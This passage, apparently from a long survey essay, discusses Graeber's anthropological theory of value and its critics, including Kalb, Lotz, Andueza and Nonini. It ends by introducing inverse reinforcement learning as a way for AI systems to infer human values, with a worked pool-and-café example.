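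Anthropologists had met this problem before. In the 1940s and 1950s, British fieldworkers easily collected elegant descriptions of clans, marriage rules and chiefly offices from people whose actual communities were quarrelsome and untidy. In 1954 Edmund Leach, who worked in highland Burma, argued that such structures exist in people's imagination, and that people make them real for a moment in ritual, as when they divide the carcass of a sacrificed ox. Usually someone does this to manipulate or change the structure. Leach left it unclear why people need these imagined structures.

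Drawing on Turner's work, Graeber argued that people have to make the whole society appear because they need an arena in which a form of value can be realized. A beautiful name is worth having because the whole village confers it, so there has to be a whole village for the length of the ceremony. This explains why the Kayapo keep some model of a complete community, but not why the model has two halves, since one undivided village could watch a naming just as well. Perhaps a gift from the other side counts for more than one from the child's own side, but that is a guess.

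### Contests inside an arena and between arenas

A Kayapo village has one main arena, and Graeber thought the kula did too, although it stretches across many islands. Most people now live among many arenas. An accountant may sing in a choir and coach a football team, and the people who admire her tax work have no opinion of her singing.

The German sociologist Max Weber had described something similar in his account of status groups, whose members share a way of life and an idea of what deserves esteem. His examples would include Prussian landowners, monks and bohemian artists. Members compete for esteem by the group's standard, and the group competes with other groups to have that standard accepted as the highest.

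Graeber illustrated this with a comparison from Daniel Wolk's paper on Weber, which circulated unpublished in Chicago. Students in the German duelling societies of Weber's day fought with swords over slights to their honour, and members of street gangs in twentieth-century Chicago and Los Angeles fought with knives. In both cases an insult led to a challenge and then a fight. But the students, many of them aristocrats, were on their way to high posts in the civil service, and they got German society to rank their kind of honour near the top. Most Americans regard a gang member's honour with contempt. The two contests look so alike that the difference in prestige must come from outside them.

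The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called such arenas fields. In the academic or artistic field, people compete for the kind of capital, such as reputation or connections, that counts there. The economic and political fields threaten to absorb the weaker ones, whose members defend their independence. Bourdieu admired the poet Baudelaire's ideal of "art for art's sake" as such a defence, and justified his own difficult prose in the same way.

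In the 2005 preface, Graeber objected that Bourdieu makes every field work like the economy, as a struggle between individuals who want as much as they can get. The economic field differs only in that people there admit it. Graeber argued that people value some parts of life because nobody is competing in them. Bourdieu had sometimes suggested that the best players are those who convince themselves of their own sincerity. Graeber wrote that selflessness is "not the strategy" but the prize. He thought that people often want the chance to act unselfishly for its own sake, and have to fight for it.

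Graeber took his example from Catherine Lutz, an anthropologist who studied American military bases abroad. She described projects in which soldiers at these bases give local people free medical care. The projects hardly change what local people think of the base, but the soldiers invariably told her that this work was what their job was really about. Graeber inferred that the army could not get them to re-enlist otherwise. He gave no re-enlistment figures, and the soldiers may have wanted Lutz to think well of them. Still, if the projects do not win over local people, the army needs another reason to keep paying for them, and the soldiers' morale is a plausible one.

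Bourdieu's account also holds up better than the objection suggests, because many people may want to do selfless work for which there are few places, and they will then compete for them. Graeber accepted that Bourdieu was almost indispensable for explaining how people get into a field or are kept out of it, but thought he said little about why anyone wants to get in.

### Who can afford to work for something other than money

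By 2005, Americans who wanted a career in publishing, charity, the arts or investigative reporting usually had to start with a year or two of unpaid or barely paid work. This kept out most poor students, even those who finished college. Graeber pointed out that these are the main professions where people can pursue a form of value other than money and still make a living. Someone without family money can therefore try to get rich, but has much less chance of earning a living from art or human rights work.

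He used this to explain why many working-class Americans voted for George W. Bush against what looked like their economic interests. A truck driver in Wyoming can imagine his son becoming a millionaire, even if he knows it is unlikely, but he can't imagine him becoming drama critic of the *New York Times*. So he resents professors and journalists more than executives, and he takes up religion or patriotism, where people like him can excel and others will tell him that university learning is overrated.

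The argument is a political polemic with almost no figures, but it implies that resentment of the educated should be strongest among people who no longer see education as a way up. Graeber noted that Black Americans and immigrants still saw it as one, and that he could not think of any Black politician elected by mocking learning. This fits the prediction, though these voters differ from poor white voters in many other ways, including how the two parties have treated them.

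Graeber argued that although people compete for money and office, politics is ultimately a contest over the power to define what is important in life, and to control the institutions that publicly recognise some kinds of action and not others. He saw the 2004 referendums on gay marriage as such contests. In these and in the campaigns against the teaching of evolution, he thought the populist right was fighting over who would control the making of people, which Turner had put at the centre of every society. Universities and hospitals do much of this work in America, and Graeber expected that if they lost it, churches, prisons and the army would take it over. He concluded that in a free society everyone would have equal power to decide what is important, and the only legitimate economic question would be how to distribute goods so that people could exercise that power.

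In 2013 Graeber made the stronger claim that political struggle "is and must always be about the meaning of life." But people who agree about what matters still have many political disputes. Two parties may both value health care and still fight over who pays for it. Graeber could reply that they had to settle the value of health care before they could fight over who pays. That may be so, but it doesn't make their fight a dispute about the meaning of life. The claim works best for cases like gay marriage, where one side wanted public recognition for something the other side thought nobody should honour.

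### Caring about the stakes without believing in the world

Each arena comes with its own picture of human beings. Economists tend to describe people who calculate, and monks describe souls in need of salvation. Someone can spend the morning with the first picture and the evening with the second, and Graeber wanted to know why this seldom troubles anyone. His answer was that people need to care about what is at stake in an arena, but don't need to believe its account of reality. He compared games and stories with cosmologies, which are accounts of what the universe contains and how it is ordered:

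| | Game | Story | Cosmology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Field of play | Time and place of the tale | Boundaries of the universe |
| Who acts | Players | Characters | Humans, gods, ancestors |
| How they act | Rules | Plot | Powers |
| What they want | Stakes | Goals | Values |

Graeber thought that following politics, like following a story or a game, makes people less likely to question its premises. A child who wants to know whether the penguins in a bedtime story get home safely does not object that penguins can't talk. A football crowd would be annoyed by someone who stopped the match to ask why the players may not use their hands. Similarly, if we care whether Britain or Spain wins a dispute over Gibraltar, we don't ask in what sense "Britain" exists. If we care which middle-aged male lawyer wins a vote on budget cuts, we may not ask why nearly all the legislators are middle-aged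 male lawyers, or whether the budget needs cutting.

Graeber argues that people may know a social arrangement is arbitrary and keep it going anyway, because they want to see who wins. Many theorists of ideology hold instead that people accept social arrangements because they come to see them as natural. If Graeber is right, pointing out that an arrangement is arbitrary will change little while people still want the prize. For example, a student who thinks examinations measure nothing important may work just as hard for the top mark.

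Graeber argued that knowing a situation is unreal can stop mattering to the people in it. His main evidence was the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues assigned student volunteers to play prisoners or guards in a basement. The experiment was planned to last two weeks, but prisoners plotted escapes, guards invented humiliating rituals, and the researchers stopped it after six days. The study is usually treated as a warning about authority, but Graeber was struck that everyone knew they were students in an experiment and that this stopped mattering once the game had begun.

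Archival research has since badly damaged the experiment's credibility. According to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, material released by Stanford's library, including tape recordings, makes clear that playing a guard did not by itself make the students cruel. *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* (2019), the academic version of this research, concluded that the experimenters directly encouraged the guards to take on their roles and act tough. Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* appeared in the same issue of *American Psychologist*. In a passage from his book on the subject, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?*, Le Texier recalls how his early enthusiasm turned to indignation as he found evidence of manipulation.

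Graeber's argument, written six years before these articles, depends on the players having become absorbed in the game without prompting. If the experimenters were urging the guards on, some guards may have been harsh because they wanted the research to succeed, and so remembered throughout that it was an experiment. This fits his idea of an audience rather well, since the guards had one in the next room. But the experiment can no longer support his claim that knowing the prison was imaginary stopped mattering. Ordinary games still give him some evidence, since people lose their tempers over cards without forgetting that they are cards, though that is far milder than a week of abuse.

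### Sacrifices to unknown spirits

The evidence from ritual is independent of the work at Stanford. Rane Willerslev reported that the Chukchi of Siberia, like other peoples there, often say they do not know or do not care which spirits they are sacrificing to. They think the sacrifice works as long as people follow the rules of the rite. Caroline Humphrey, who also studied Siberian shamanism, wrote that taking part requires no personal commitment of belief. In Madagascar, especially among its more egalitarian peoples, Graeber and other fieldworkers had trouble describing any fixed cosmology. Healers and mediums made up lists of spirits more or less as they went along, and different myths described quite different universes. People accepted this as long as the ritual brought the health or good harvest they wanted.

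These cases show that people can take part in a ritual seriously without a settled account of the beings it addresses, but they don't show that belief plays no part. A family that kills a reindeer to cure a sick child presumably thinks the sacrifice might help. Football is different, because the game creates the goals that players want to score, whereas the child's health matters with or without a ritual. In a note on astrology, Graeber came close to conceding that belief matters when he said that people who are confident the system works need no explanation of how. That confidence is an important belief. His claim survives as the narrower one that people can do without a theory of why a practice works more easily than scholars of religion have supposed.

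Some believers do insist on the details. According to Mosko, Trobriand magicians must call on a spell's dead owners by name, and Christians have fought over single words in a creed. Graeber suggested that people claim ultimate truth for their picture of the world when several arenas compete and one group wants its own arena to take priority, a move he called "the ontological gambit". He thought that the revealed religions may have begun this way, and that science arose partly as a reply to them. The playful cosmologies, by contrast, come from societies that are broadly egalitarian and also have few competing arenas, so we can't tell from his examples which condition explains the playfulness. Chiefs might demand exact doctrine to protect their rank even where arenas hardly competed.

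### Ranking values without a rule

People who move between arenas sometimes have to choose between them, as when a rehearsal falls on a child's birthday. Graeber saw no reason to think they need explicit metavalues, which are criteria for ranking one form of value above another. Most of us balance work, family, politics and religion for decades without them. Nobody can write a formula for how far a painter may neglect her family for her art, and he thought even proposing one would be odd and probably offensive. Whole societies can also manage without explicit metavalues, though they sometimes argue openly about which value comes first, as church and secular rulers did for centuries in medieval Europe.

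An economist could reply that the painter's choices reveal her ranking whether or not she can state it. If she chose consistently in similar circumstances, an observer might work out a rate at which she gives up family time for painting. But to defend herself to her daughter, she would talk about this birthday and this exhibition rather than that rate, and her daughter would judge whether the reasons were good enough. Graeber's argument is about how people make and justify such decisions, so a formula that predicted them would not refute it.

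He thought that explicit metavalues, when they do appear, often begin as infravalues. An infravalue is a standard that people must meet to pursue something else. Scientists who seek the truth must be consistent and make claims that others can check. Poets need food and some degree of safety. People can enjoy meeting such a standard, as when they do a job extremely well, but they don't usually see it as the purpose of the activity.

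Efficiency is Graeber's clearest case of an infravalue that became a metavalue. Free-market economists say that they take no position on what consumers should want, and efficiency is by definition a way of getting something else. But once governments use efficiency to decide where resources go, it also determines which pursuits can continue. Horacio Ortiz studied securities analysts who insisted that trading was "just technical" and had nothing to do with morality or politics, and he found that their idea of an efficient market was thoroughly moral and political. Most people want food and shelter so that they can do other things, but twentieth-century socialist states turned such needs into a metavalue in a similar way when they cited everyone's need for food, housing and medicine to justify suppressing religion and dissent.

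Graeber applied this to the British government's attempt, after the 2008 financial crash, to remake universities on market lines. He thought this perverse, because the banks had just failed and the universities had not. Ministers assumed that students go to university to raise their future income. He reported that when students occupied dozens of campuses in protest, their first demand in every case was that education be recognized as a value in itself.

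He explained the policy as a pre-emptive attack, made because financiers had lost their claim to understand value and universities were the most likely place for a rival account to develop. He offered no direct evidence of this motive, and a government that had just bailed out its banks had a simpler reason to shift the cost of teaching onto students. The occupations are better evidence for his theory, because the students were arguing about what education is for as well as who should pay.

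### Sixteen anthropologists and no agreement

Graeber wrote the 2013 essay as a postscript to a two-part collection in the anthropology journal *HAU*. The collection grew out of a roundtable at James Cook University in Australia, to which Ton Otto and Willerslev had invited sixteen anthropologists from eight countries. Otto and Willerslev (2013), in *Introduction*, report that nearly everyone agreed that no contemporary anthropological theory of value existed yet, but that participants disagreed about whether anyone should want one. The two editors could not agree either, and after several failed drafts they published an edited transcript of their argument instead of a normal introduction.

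Willerslev argued that fieldworkers do best when they act like guerrillas, using unfamiliar ideas from the places they study to expose weaknesses in the large theories of other disciplines. He called this an "anti-theory" of value and thought a general theory would weaken it. Otto wanted to combine these attacks into what he called open battle. He considered the link between action and value, which he traced to Munn, Turner and Graeber, the most promising basis for a theory.

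The contribution that best tested their disagreement was Michael Lambek's *The value of (performative) acts*. Lambek took from Aristotle and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt a distinction between making and doing. Making a table leaves a product, but doing something like promising or taking a wedding vow leaves no product of that kind. Marx had explained how labour is stored in commodities, and Lambek asked what stores the value of acts. According to *Prologue* (Otto and Willerslev 2013), his answer was that acts live on in the stories people tell about them, in the sacred formulas people repeat, and in gifts, which store the value of giving as commodities store the value of labour. If people stop telling the stories and repeating the words, the value can quickly disappear.

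Lambek also distinguished choosing from judging. People choose between goods that have a common measure, such as a price, but ethical values have none, so people have to judge how to balance them. Graeber cited this approvingly, since it fits his example of the painter who has no formula. But he and Lambek differ over production. Turner had treated raising children as production, whereas Lambek kept production apart from ethical action. Raising a child seems to involve both. Parents hope that years of feeding and teaching will produce a capable adult, but they also make promises to the child, and breaking one matters even if the child turns out well.

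Willerslev admired Lambek's earlier work but thought this essay failed. He thought it piled up examples to show something anthropologists already knew, that there are many values and all are connected with action. He could say the same of Graeber's theory. Graeber thought giving up on a general account would be "very bad news" for anthropology, because comparing what people pursue in different places assumes that they are in some way pursuing the same sort of thing.

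Another paper in the collection suggests that the general account can be useful in a particular case. Morten Nielsen studied young men building roads in southern Mozambique for Chinese employers. They called their pay a handout and felt their employers did not treat them as proper persons. Their view of the work changed once they had saved enough to buy a bag of cement. The road became connected with a house they would build, and through the house with marriage, kin and perhaps the status of a citizen. Their wage had not changed, but in Graeber's terms, they could now see how to turn it into something that counted before an audience they cared about.

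At the end of his postscript, Graeber disagreed with Joel Robbins, whose paper used Dumont's theory to ask whether a society has one highest value or several. Robbins had set aside Munn's and Turner's work because they studied "value" in the singular and he was concerned with "values". That restored the division Munn and Turner had tried to overcome. Graeber also objected to how Robbins drew the limits of a society. Robbins argued that the Hasidic Jews of Brooklyn, one of his cases, keep scripture, home and business in three separate languages and organise all three around freeing men to study the Torah. Graeber found this analysis sound on its own terms. But a Hasidic man in an airport or a police cell is in an arena whose rules he did little to make, and Torah study is not the highest value there. It ranks highest only inside a boundary that the community works to maintain, and Graeber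 called that work a political project.

The objection applies to the Kayapo too, since calling their village a single arena also draws a boundary around it. Graeber accepted this, and suggested that many of the small societies anthropologists once treated as self-contained may have begun as deliberate attempts to create a place for pursuing a particular form of value. To support that suggestion, historians would need evidence of who left whom, and of what those who left said they wanted to pursue.

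## What critics and later users made of the theory (2002 to 2026)

Graeber had hoped that his 2001 book would provoke Turner and others into a wide debate, but he reported in his 2013 postscript that it had not. He blamed the timing, since anthropologists had just come to regard grand theories of their own as pretentious, even as a remnant of colonialism, though they still borrowed theories from European philosophers. He also suspected that colleagues found it hard to see one person as both a theorist and an activist. His writing on value and politics for magazines such as *Harper's* caused more discussion than his scholarly essays on similar topics.

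### Widely cited, seldom argued with

By Graeber's account, anthropologists now thought of Munn as a theorist of time and space rather than of value, and only a limited number had taken up Turner's ideas. In 2002 Paul Eiss and David Pedersen edited a collection meant to bring value back to the centre of the discipline. Graeber called it a valiant effort that "made little headway". Few people noticed when some of Turner's essays on Marx finally appeared in 2006 and 2008.

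Other anthropologists who have surveyed the field are more positive. Dalsgaard and Otto (2014), in *Value, Transvaluation and Globalization*, described a revival of interest in value, citing first Graeber's book and the Eiss and Pedersen collection. Otto recalled that people at the James Cook University workshop often discussed Munn's *The Fame of Gawa*, which he read as a book about the standard by which Gawans judge success. Souleles, Archer and Thaning (2023), in *Introduction to special issue*, wrote that anthropologists had put "tremendous effort" into value theory. They described its subject as what groups of people find important and how they create it through their relationships, which is close to Munn's and Turner's view.

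So Graeber was too pessimistic about the subject but partly right about the debate. Willerslev observed that very few of the sixteen workshop papers made clear how they contributed to a general theory. DuBois and Salas noted in *Value and politics* (2021) that people who introduce collections on value struggle to say what the papers have in common, or even what "value" means. Anthropologists often cited the 2001 book, but few tested its theory.

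Some of the most detailed criticism appeared after Turner died in 2015 and Graeber in 2020. In 2021 two anthropologists published talks on the book that they had given at a seminar in Graeber's memory at the London School of Economics. One of them was Chris Gregory, and Graeber had used his work on the ranked goods of the Mae-Enga. In *What is the false coin of our own dreams?*, Gregory (2021) said that he had begun to understand the book only after reading four of Graeber's later ones, and he treated all five as a single study of how people picture wealth. Economists picture wealth as a heap of goods or as scarce goods, while Graeber wanted to picture it as the people a society brings up. Gregory thought this vision radical, but added that Graeber had taken only a few steps towards a theory.

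The other speaker was Don Kalb, an anthropologist at the University of Bergen. He wanted the book to explain how capitalism works and found that it did not.

### The weaver and the mill

Suppose a woman takes ten hours to weave a shawl by hand, and then a mill starts making the same shawl with two hours of labour. Buyers will soon refuse to pay her much more than they pay the mill, so she must work far longer for the same money or give up. She is as skilled as before, and her neighbours may admire her work as much as ever.

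Marx called the tendency behind her trouble the law of value. Owners compete, so each tries to make things with less labour than the others. The normal amount of labour needed keeps falling, and every seller has to keep up, even those who have never heard of their competitors. Firms move to places where labour is cheaper. Workers and whole towns that fall behind lose their jobs.

Kalb (2025), in *No Outside? Then What?*, a chapter of his book *Value and Worthlessness*, argues that Graeber's theory leaves out this pressure. He shares Graeber's hope of bringing economic value and moral values into one account, but thinks Graeber ended up with value in its everyday sense, as whatever people find important for a full life. According to Kalb, Graeber's key term was "constituent imagination", which Graeber took from Italian Marxists and used for people's power to invent the worlds they live in.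 Marx's law works "behind people's back", so Kalb considers it the opposite of something people imagine and choose. He also complains that Graeber preferred the term "creative powers" to labour power, the capacity to work that people sell to an employer. Kalb sees this as an attempt to wish the employer away.

Some of these criticisms are mistaken. Kalb says that Graeber's theory hardly mentions labour. He also takes the figure of 7 percent for cars as a share of what American consumers spend, but Graeber offered it as a share of their creative energies. Kalb writes that none of Graeber's work anticipated the rise of a nationalist right with values of its own, but Graeber had discussed such a right in his 2005 preface, on working-class support for George W. Bush.

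Graeber also did not think that people simply choose their world. In 2013 he said that Marx had asked why people who make their world together end up with one that few of them like and nobody controls. In 2001 he had written that people today live under the most totalizing system of evaluation in history, by which he meant the market.

Still, Kalb's main point holds, because Graeber acknowledged the market's pressure without explaining it. His pie chart shows how a society divided its work in one year, but not why the hand weavers' share shrinks. Competition and productivity explain that, and an analyst can't derive either from the idea that actions matter when others recognise them.

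Turner's version is less open to Kalb's objection. In a 2008 article, Turner argued that what people count as production depends on the need that their whole system of work serves. Under capitalism, firms must keep expanding value, and that need decides which work counts. Turner had read Diane Elson, a Marxist economist who in 1979 answered critics of Marx's theory of prices. The critics had shown that nobody could reliably turn hours of labour into prices. Elson replied that this refuted Ricardo, and that Marx had asked what happens to people's work when each hour of it counts only as a fraction of all the labour in the world market. Kalb accepts Turner's approach and says that Graeber abandoned it for those of Sahlins and Marcel Mauss, the French theorist of the gift. Kalb's objection therefore bears more on Graeber's version than on the idea that value lies in actions.

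Kalb replaces Graeber's theory with the idea of a "value regime", meaning the pressure that world competition puts on a particular place, together with the claims that people there make in return, for as long as the arrangement lasts. His main case is Poland, where he studied workers in Wrocław. They had belonged to a large movement for worker self-management, first against the socialist state and then against the governments that brought in the market. They lost control of their factories, and with it the kindergartens, clinics and holiday camps that the factories ran. Meanwhile, educated Poles told them they were worthless. Kalb calls this a double devaluation and uses it to explain why workers who had been on the left turned to the radical right.

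Half of this story is about the law of value, which Graeber's theory can't supply, but the theory does well with the other half, which is about recognition. The workers resented losing their jobs, and also resented an audience of politicians and journalists who had decided that their work no longer counted. Graeber had said that politics is a contest over who decides what counts.

The anthropologist Ida Susser objected that Kalb paid too little attention to the left. She had studied the Yellow Vests, a French protest movement, and argued that people who share resources and find their own thinkers are showing signs of a new left. Kalb replied in May 2026 that the Polish workers had done both and moved right. He thinks France's more generous welfare state and shared life in the streets helped turn the Yellow Vests left, though working-class areas in the north and east of France moved right.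 He concedes that political outcomes depend partly on chance. A value regime can help explain why people are angry, but on this evidence neither it nor Graeber's account of arenas predicts whom they will vote for.

### Everyday communism

In *Debt* (2011), his history of money and obligation, Graeber used the term "everyday communism" for acts like passing the salt at dinner or giving a stranger a cigarette, in which one person gives what he can, the other takes what he needs, and the giver keeps no account. He thought it might be the foundation of all human relations, with exchange and hierarchy built on top. He said that even capitalist firms mostly run this way internally, and gave the example of Apple, which began with small groups of engineers working in one another's garages.

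Lotz (2015), in *The Return of Abstract Universalism*, criticized Graeber from a Marxist position, arguing that nobody ever shares in general. Before one smoker can give another a cigarette, somebody has to make and sell cigarettes, and people have to come to need them. Sharing food under capitalism is a different act from sharing it in the Middle Ages, because people get the food differently. Lotz also argued that Apple consists of much more than friendly engineers, pointing to the more than 300,000 workers at Foxconn, a company that makes its products. If the communism Graeber described underlies every society, he argued, it also underlies fascist ones, so it can't help anyone tell one society from another. It isn't always moral either, since two killers may generously pass each other a gun.

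Lotz calls this essentialism, the belief that people have a fixed social nature regardless of their history. He says readers should not extend his criticism to the rest of Graeber's work, but it may apply to the value theory, which is also meant to cover every society.

Lotz says that *Debt* lacks attention to social form. His criticism does not apply to the theory's central definition, which ties the value of an act to one particular social whole. Feeding a visitor on Gawa can lead to fame because there is a kula, while in a town without one the same act is kind but will not make anyone known across the sea.

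His criticism has more force against Graeber's belief in a general human power to create, which Graeber thought a Hagen wife has whoever she is married to. Graeber would not have been embarrassed by the charge. "Any theoretical term is an implicit statement about human nature," he wrote in 2013, and Marx's remark about the architect and the bee is also about people in every period. Assuming this power lets Graeber say that guests at a pig exchange and buyers of a futon both overlook somebody's work. To explain how they come to overlook it, he also had to describe the exchange and the shop, which he did. The objection holds wherever he appeals to creativity without describing the setting in which people use it.

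In *Fragments of an Anarchist Anthropology* (2004), Graeber suggested that modern capitalism is a newer version of slavery, in which people rent themselves out instead of being sold. Lotz replied that this makes capitalism nothing new. The comparison shows how much an employer controls during working hours. But a slave can usually name the person who forces him to work, while a weaver can be ruined by a mill whose owner may not know she exists.

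### How to tell what is important

Kalb and Lotz both think Graeber left something out. Defining value as the importance of actions raises a different problem, because an observer needs some way to find out how important an action is. There are at least three ways to do this: measuring the effort people put into something, watching what they honour in public, or asking them what matters.

A job's importance can look different depending on whether we judge it by the effort spent on it, the honour it receives or what people say about it. A hospital may use far more hours of cleaning than of heart surgery, yet hang portraits of surgeons and none of cleaners. Patients, if asked, may say that both jobs are vital, or that a kind nurse mattered more to them than either.

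Graeber used different tests of value at different times. In the pie chart he used the share of effort, and in his 2013 account of audiences he used recognition. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he took well-paid employees' belief that their work was pointless as the best evidence that it was worthless, even though they put in the hours and often had impressive titles.

A defender can answer that Turner's distinction between production and realization already allows for the disagreement. On this view the cleaners have produced a great deal of value and realized little of it, and the theory is meant to reveal that gap. If recognition were the only test of value, nobody could say that a hospital undervalues its cleaners, and there would be no fetishism or exploitation to discover.

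This is a good answer, but it needs a way to tell overlooked work from useless work. A man who spends ten years in his shed on a perpetual motion machine gets no recognition either, but it would be odd to say that he has produced a great deal of unrealized value. Marx could deal with such cases because he counted only socially necessary labour, so hours spent making coats that nobody wants add no value. Employers and customers enforce this standard for paid work, but nobody enforces it for unpaid work, and Graeber did not propose a substitute.

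One could judge how important work is by what happens when it stops. If the cleaners stay at home for a week, wards will close, whereas the inventor could give up tomorrow without anyone noticing. This test, which uses the same principle as a strike, would separate these two cases, though it would not settle every case. A village can get through the week without its finest singer, but the Kayapo would still say that a beautiful performance matters more than most of what they do on an ordinary day.

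The difficulty is smaller in a single arena. If Gawans share one standard of success, as Otto thinks, an observer there can ask who has done well and get answers that largely agree. A hospital has several audiences, so "important" has no definite meaning there until the observer says to whom. Andueza, in *Value, (use) values, and the ecologies of capital* (2020), makes a similar point about work in general. An employer judges a working day by its profit, and the worker judges it by what it does for the life she is trying to lead. Andueza treats the resulting conflict as a permanent feature of capitalism. Asking whether the employer or the worker has measured the day's importance correctly would be a mistake.

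Knowing whose opinion counts doesn't explain why anyone starts to care about it. Graeber's account of tokens explains why a quilter who already wants a ribbon keeps sewing, but not why she took up quilting rather than chess. Munn had part of an answer, because Gawan children learn at family meals to admire giving, years before they can want a shell. Where people can choose among many arenas, a researcher would have to follow them as they enter one and give up another.

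### Larger wholes without borders

The theory needs larger wholes, but Graeber did not think the world divides into separate societies with clear edges. He wrote in 2001 that any real situation is likely to involve several "imaginary totalities", each built around a different idea of value. Kalb nevertheless accuses him of returning to the bounded cultures of older anthropology, because the book contains little about how places affect one another across the world market.

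The theory has a problem if the wholes exist only in people's imagination, because two people may imagine different ones, and the same act would then have two values or none. A Kayapo leader and his rival, for example, might each speak for the sake of a complete village but picture different families leading it.

In most cases people need to agree only on enough to keep a shared activity going. Two quilters can disagree about what the county fair stands for, as long as they accept its judges. If quilters stopped accepting the judges, the fair would split or close, which an observer could see. An imagined whole can thus leave evidence in what people do, such as turning up, obeying a ruling or walking out. Lotz also denies that society is a thing with properties that a researcher can find. He thinks a theorist must reconstruct the whole in thought, whereas Graeber thought the people concerned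 were already imagining it, so an observer can at least ask them about it.

This answer works for only one of Graeber's two definitions. Although someone can find an act meaningful within a whole that has no exact borders, nobody can calculate a share of an unbounded total. When Graeber gave cars 7 percent of Americans' creative energies, he assumed that Americans are a closed group. But an American car contains parts that Mexican workers made, and an American mother may leave her baby with a nurse who grew up in Manila, where other people did the work of raising her. The total would have to include the work of all these people.

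Marx's total was the labour of the whole world market, which can ruin a weaver whether or not anyone imagines it. But that total includes only labour for the market. Graeber wanted to include the unpaid work of parents and the efforts of singers, so he gave up a definite total. His theory and Marx's therefore describe different kinds of whole, and many people live in both at once.

### Maize fields and a river

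Andueza's article for geographers combines the two. He begins with Neil Smith, who argued in 1984 that capitalism produces nature, meaning that the pursuit of profit shapes fields, forests and rivers. Andueza accepts this but thinks Smith made the process sound too smooth, because seasons, soils and the purposes of the people who live on the land get in the way.

He describes those purposes through the idea of use-value, Marx's term for what makes a thing useful. Marxists have often understood it as physical usefulness, such as a coat's ability to keep out the cold. Andueza follows Bolívar Echeverría, a Mexican-Ecuadorian philosopher, who held that things are useful only for some purpose, and that people learn their purposes as members of a particular society. Marx said little about where these purposes come from, so Andueza draws on Turner and Graeber, who explained how people come to care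 about some kinds of action more than others.

His best example comes from the Mexican scholar Armando Bartra. Plantations in Mexico's coastal valleys need many workers for sowing and harvest and few in between. They pay workers only for the days they need them, but the workers have to eat all year. The workers can do so because their families grow maize, beans and squash together on small mountain plots called milpas. According to Bartra, the plantations would not be viable without this food. The owner's accounts record the cheap seasonal labour but not the family's work in the milpa.

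This extends to land Graeber's point about the employer who does not see who raised his joiner. Maize plots that look backward to an economist survive partly because a modern business depends on them and partly because the people who tend them think they are worth tending. Marx's theory explains the plantation's interest in the plots, but understanding the family's interest takes fieldwork like Munn's and Turner's. Andueza does not report what these families say about their plots. His article shows how the two theories could work together, but it is not yet an ethnography that uses both.

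Andueza's combination also offers a reply to Kalb, who doubts that anybody now lives outside capital. Andueza agrees that there is no separate place where people are free of it, but he argues that their own purposes survive inside capitalist work, because a company cannot get anything done without workers who have their own reasons for doing it. Here he borrows the term "vernacular" from the social critic Ivan Illich, who used it for the ways of cooking, building, speaking and giving birth that people learn from one another rather than from a state or a firm.

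The theory of action is harder to extend to nature. Andueza gives the example of a river that a company wants to dam. An engineer may record the river as energy and an investor may record it as future income, but neither record includes people's shared history with the river or the life in it. Turner and Graeber's theory can explain how people have made the river matter by fishing, travelling and telling stories. It accounts less well for the fish, because it holds that value requires an audience and the fish do not belong to one. A defender of the river would have to speak for the fish before an audience of people.

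### A church garden in North Carolina

Don Nonini, an anthropologist at the University of North Carolina, brought a more ethnographic case into the argument over Kalb's book. In *How is Workers’ Labor Power “Inside” Yet “Beyond” Capital?* (2026), he agrees with Kalb that nobody lives outside capitalism and calls Kalb's criticism of Graeber devastating. But he thinks Kalb neglected how workers use their own labour for themselves and for people who depend on them.

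His example comes from research done from 2009 to 2011 in Clarketon, a poor settlement of a few hundred African Americans in eastern North Carolina. Large white-owned farms and six prisons surrounded it. Most adults with paid work had jobs at a poultry plant. They feared that their children would end up in fast-food jobs, gangs or the prisons that already held many of their relatives.

Richard Hemmings, a Baptist minister, ran a garden of more than eleven acres on land a parishioner had given. Fifteen to twenty young people worked there with a garden manager, a beekeeper, a tractor mechanic and several retired volunteers. The young people could sell their produce at a farmers' market and save the money for college, take it home to their families, or give it to elderly and disabled neighbours. Hemmings taught them that growing and sharing food was something they owed one another. He contrasted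 this with an economy that sorts people into "less than, greater than".

Nonini does not use Turner's theory, but it fits the garden well. The vegetables matter, but the adults are mainly trying to form a certain kind of person, and they have set up a place where people who know the young gardeners see and value their work. A Baining gardener would understand why giving the food away is the best part. The case also supports Kalb's objection, because the congregation's values do not explain why the poultry plant and the prisons were there, or why a teenager's labour was worth so little to local employers.

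The young people's harvest passed through both kinds of whole. A box of squash sold at the farmers' market for the going price, whoever had grown it, but when one of them took a box to a disabled neighbour, it mattered a good deal who brought it. Nonini quotes the minister at length and the young gardeners not at all, so his post shows what the adults hoped the work would mean, but not whether the teenagers cared more about the neighbour's thanks or the money for college.

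## What AI value learners observe now (2000 to 2026)

Counting the boxes of squash that left the Clarketon garden would not show what the young gardeners cared about. AI researchers face the same difficulty when they build a value learner, a system meant to infer what people value from evidence. As evidence, they have tried people's actions, their preferences between two answers, written principles, and interviews.

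### A reward behind the behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a score, called a reward, for what it does. A designer writes the rule that sets the scores, and the system searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem. They imagined an observer who watches someone already behaving in the best possible way and has to work out what reward would make that behaviour best.

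In symbols, a person in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Her policy π gives the action she takes in each state. R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward she can expect from there onwards, R(s) + γR(s′) + γ²R(s″) and so on. The observer knows everything except R. Her policy is optimal if no other action would, on average, take her to better states:

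Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and every action a.

The sums run over all the states she might reach next. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the rule that a best policy must choose the best action at every step.

Suppose a woman leaving work can turn left to a swimming pool or right to a café, and she stays wherever she goes. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying in a place is worth ten times its reward. She always turns left, so 10R(pool) must be at least 10R(café), and the observer learns that she likes the pool at least as much as the café. Rewards of 5 for the pool and 1 for the café fit what she does, but so do 1 and 0.9, or 0 and 0. Now suppose the pool is closed on half the days, and on those days she finds only an empty car park, which is worth nothing to her. If she still always turns left,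 the pool must be worth at least twice as much to her as the café. Watching her in more settings narrows the range of possible rewards, provided she always does what is best for her.

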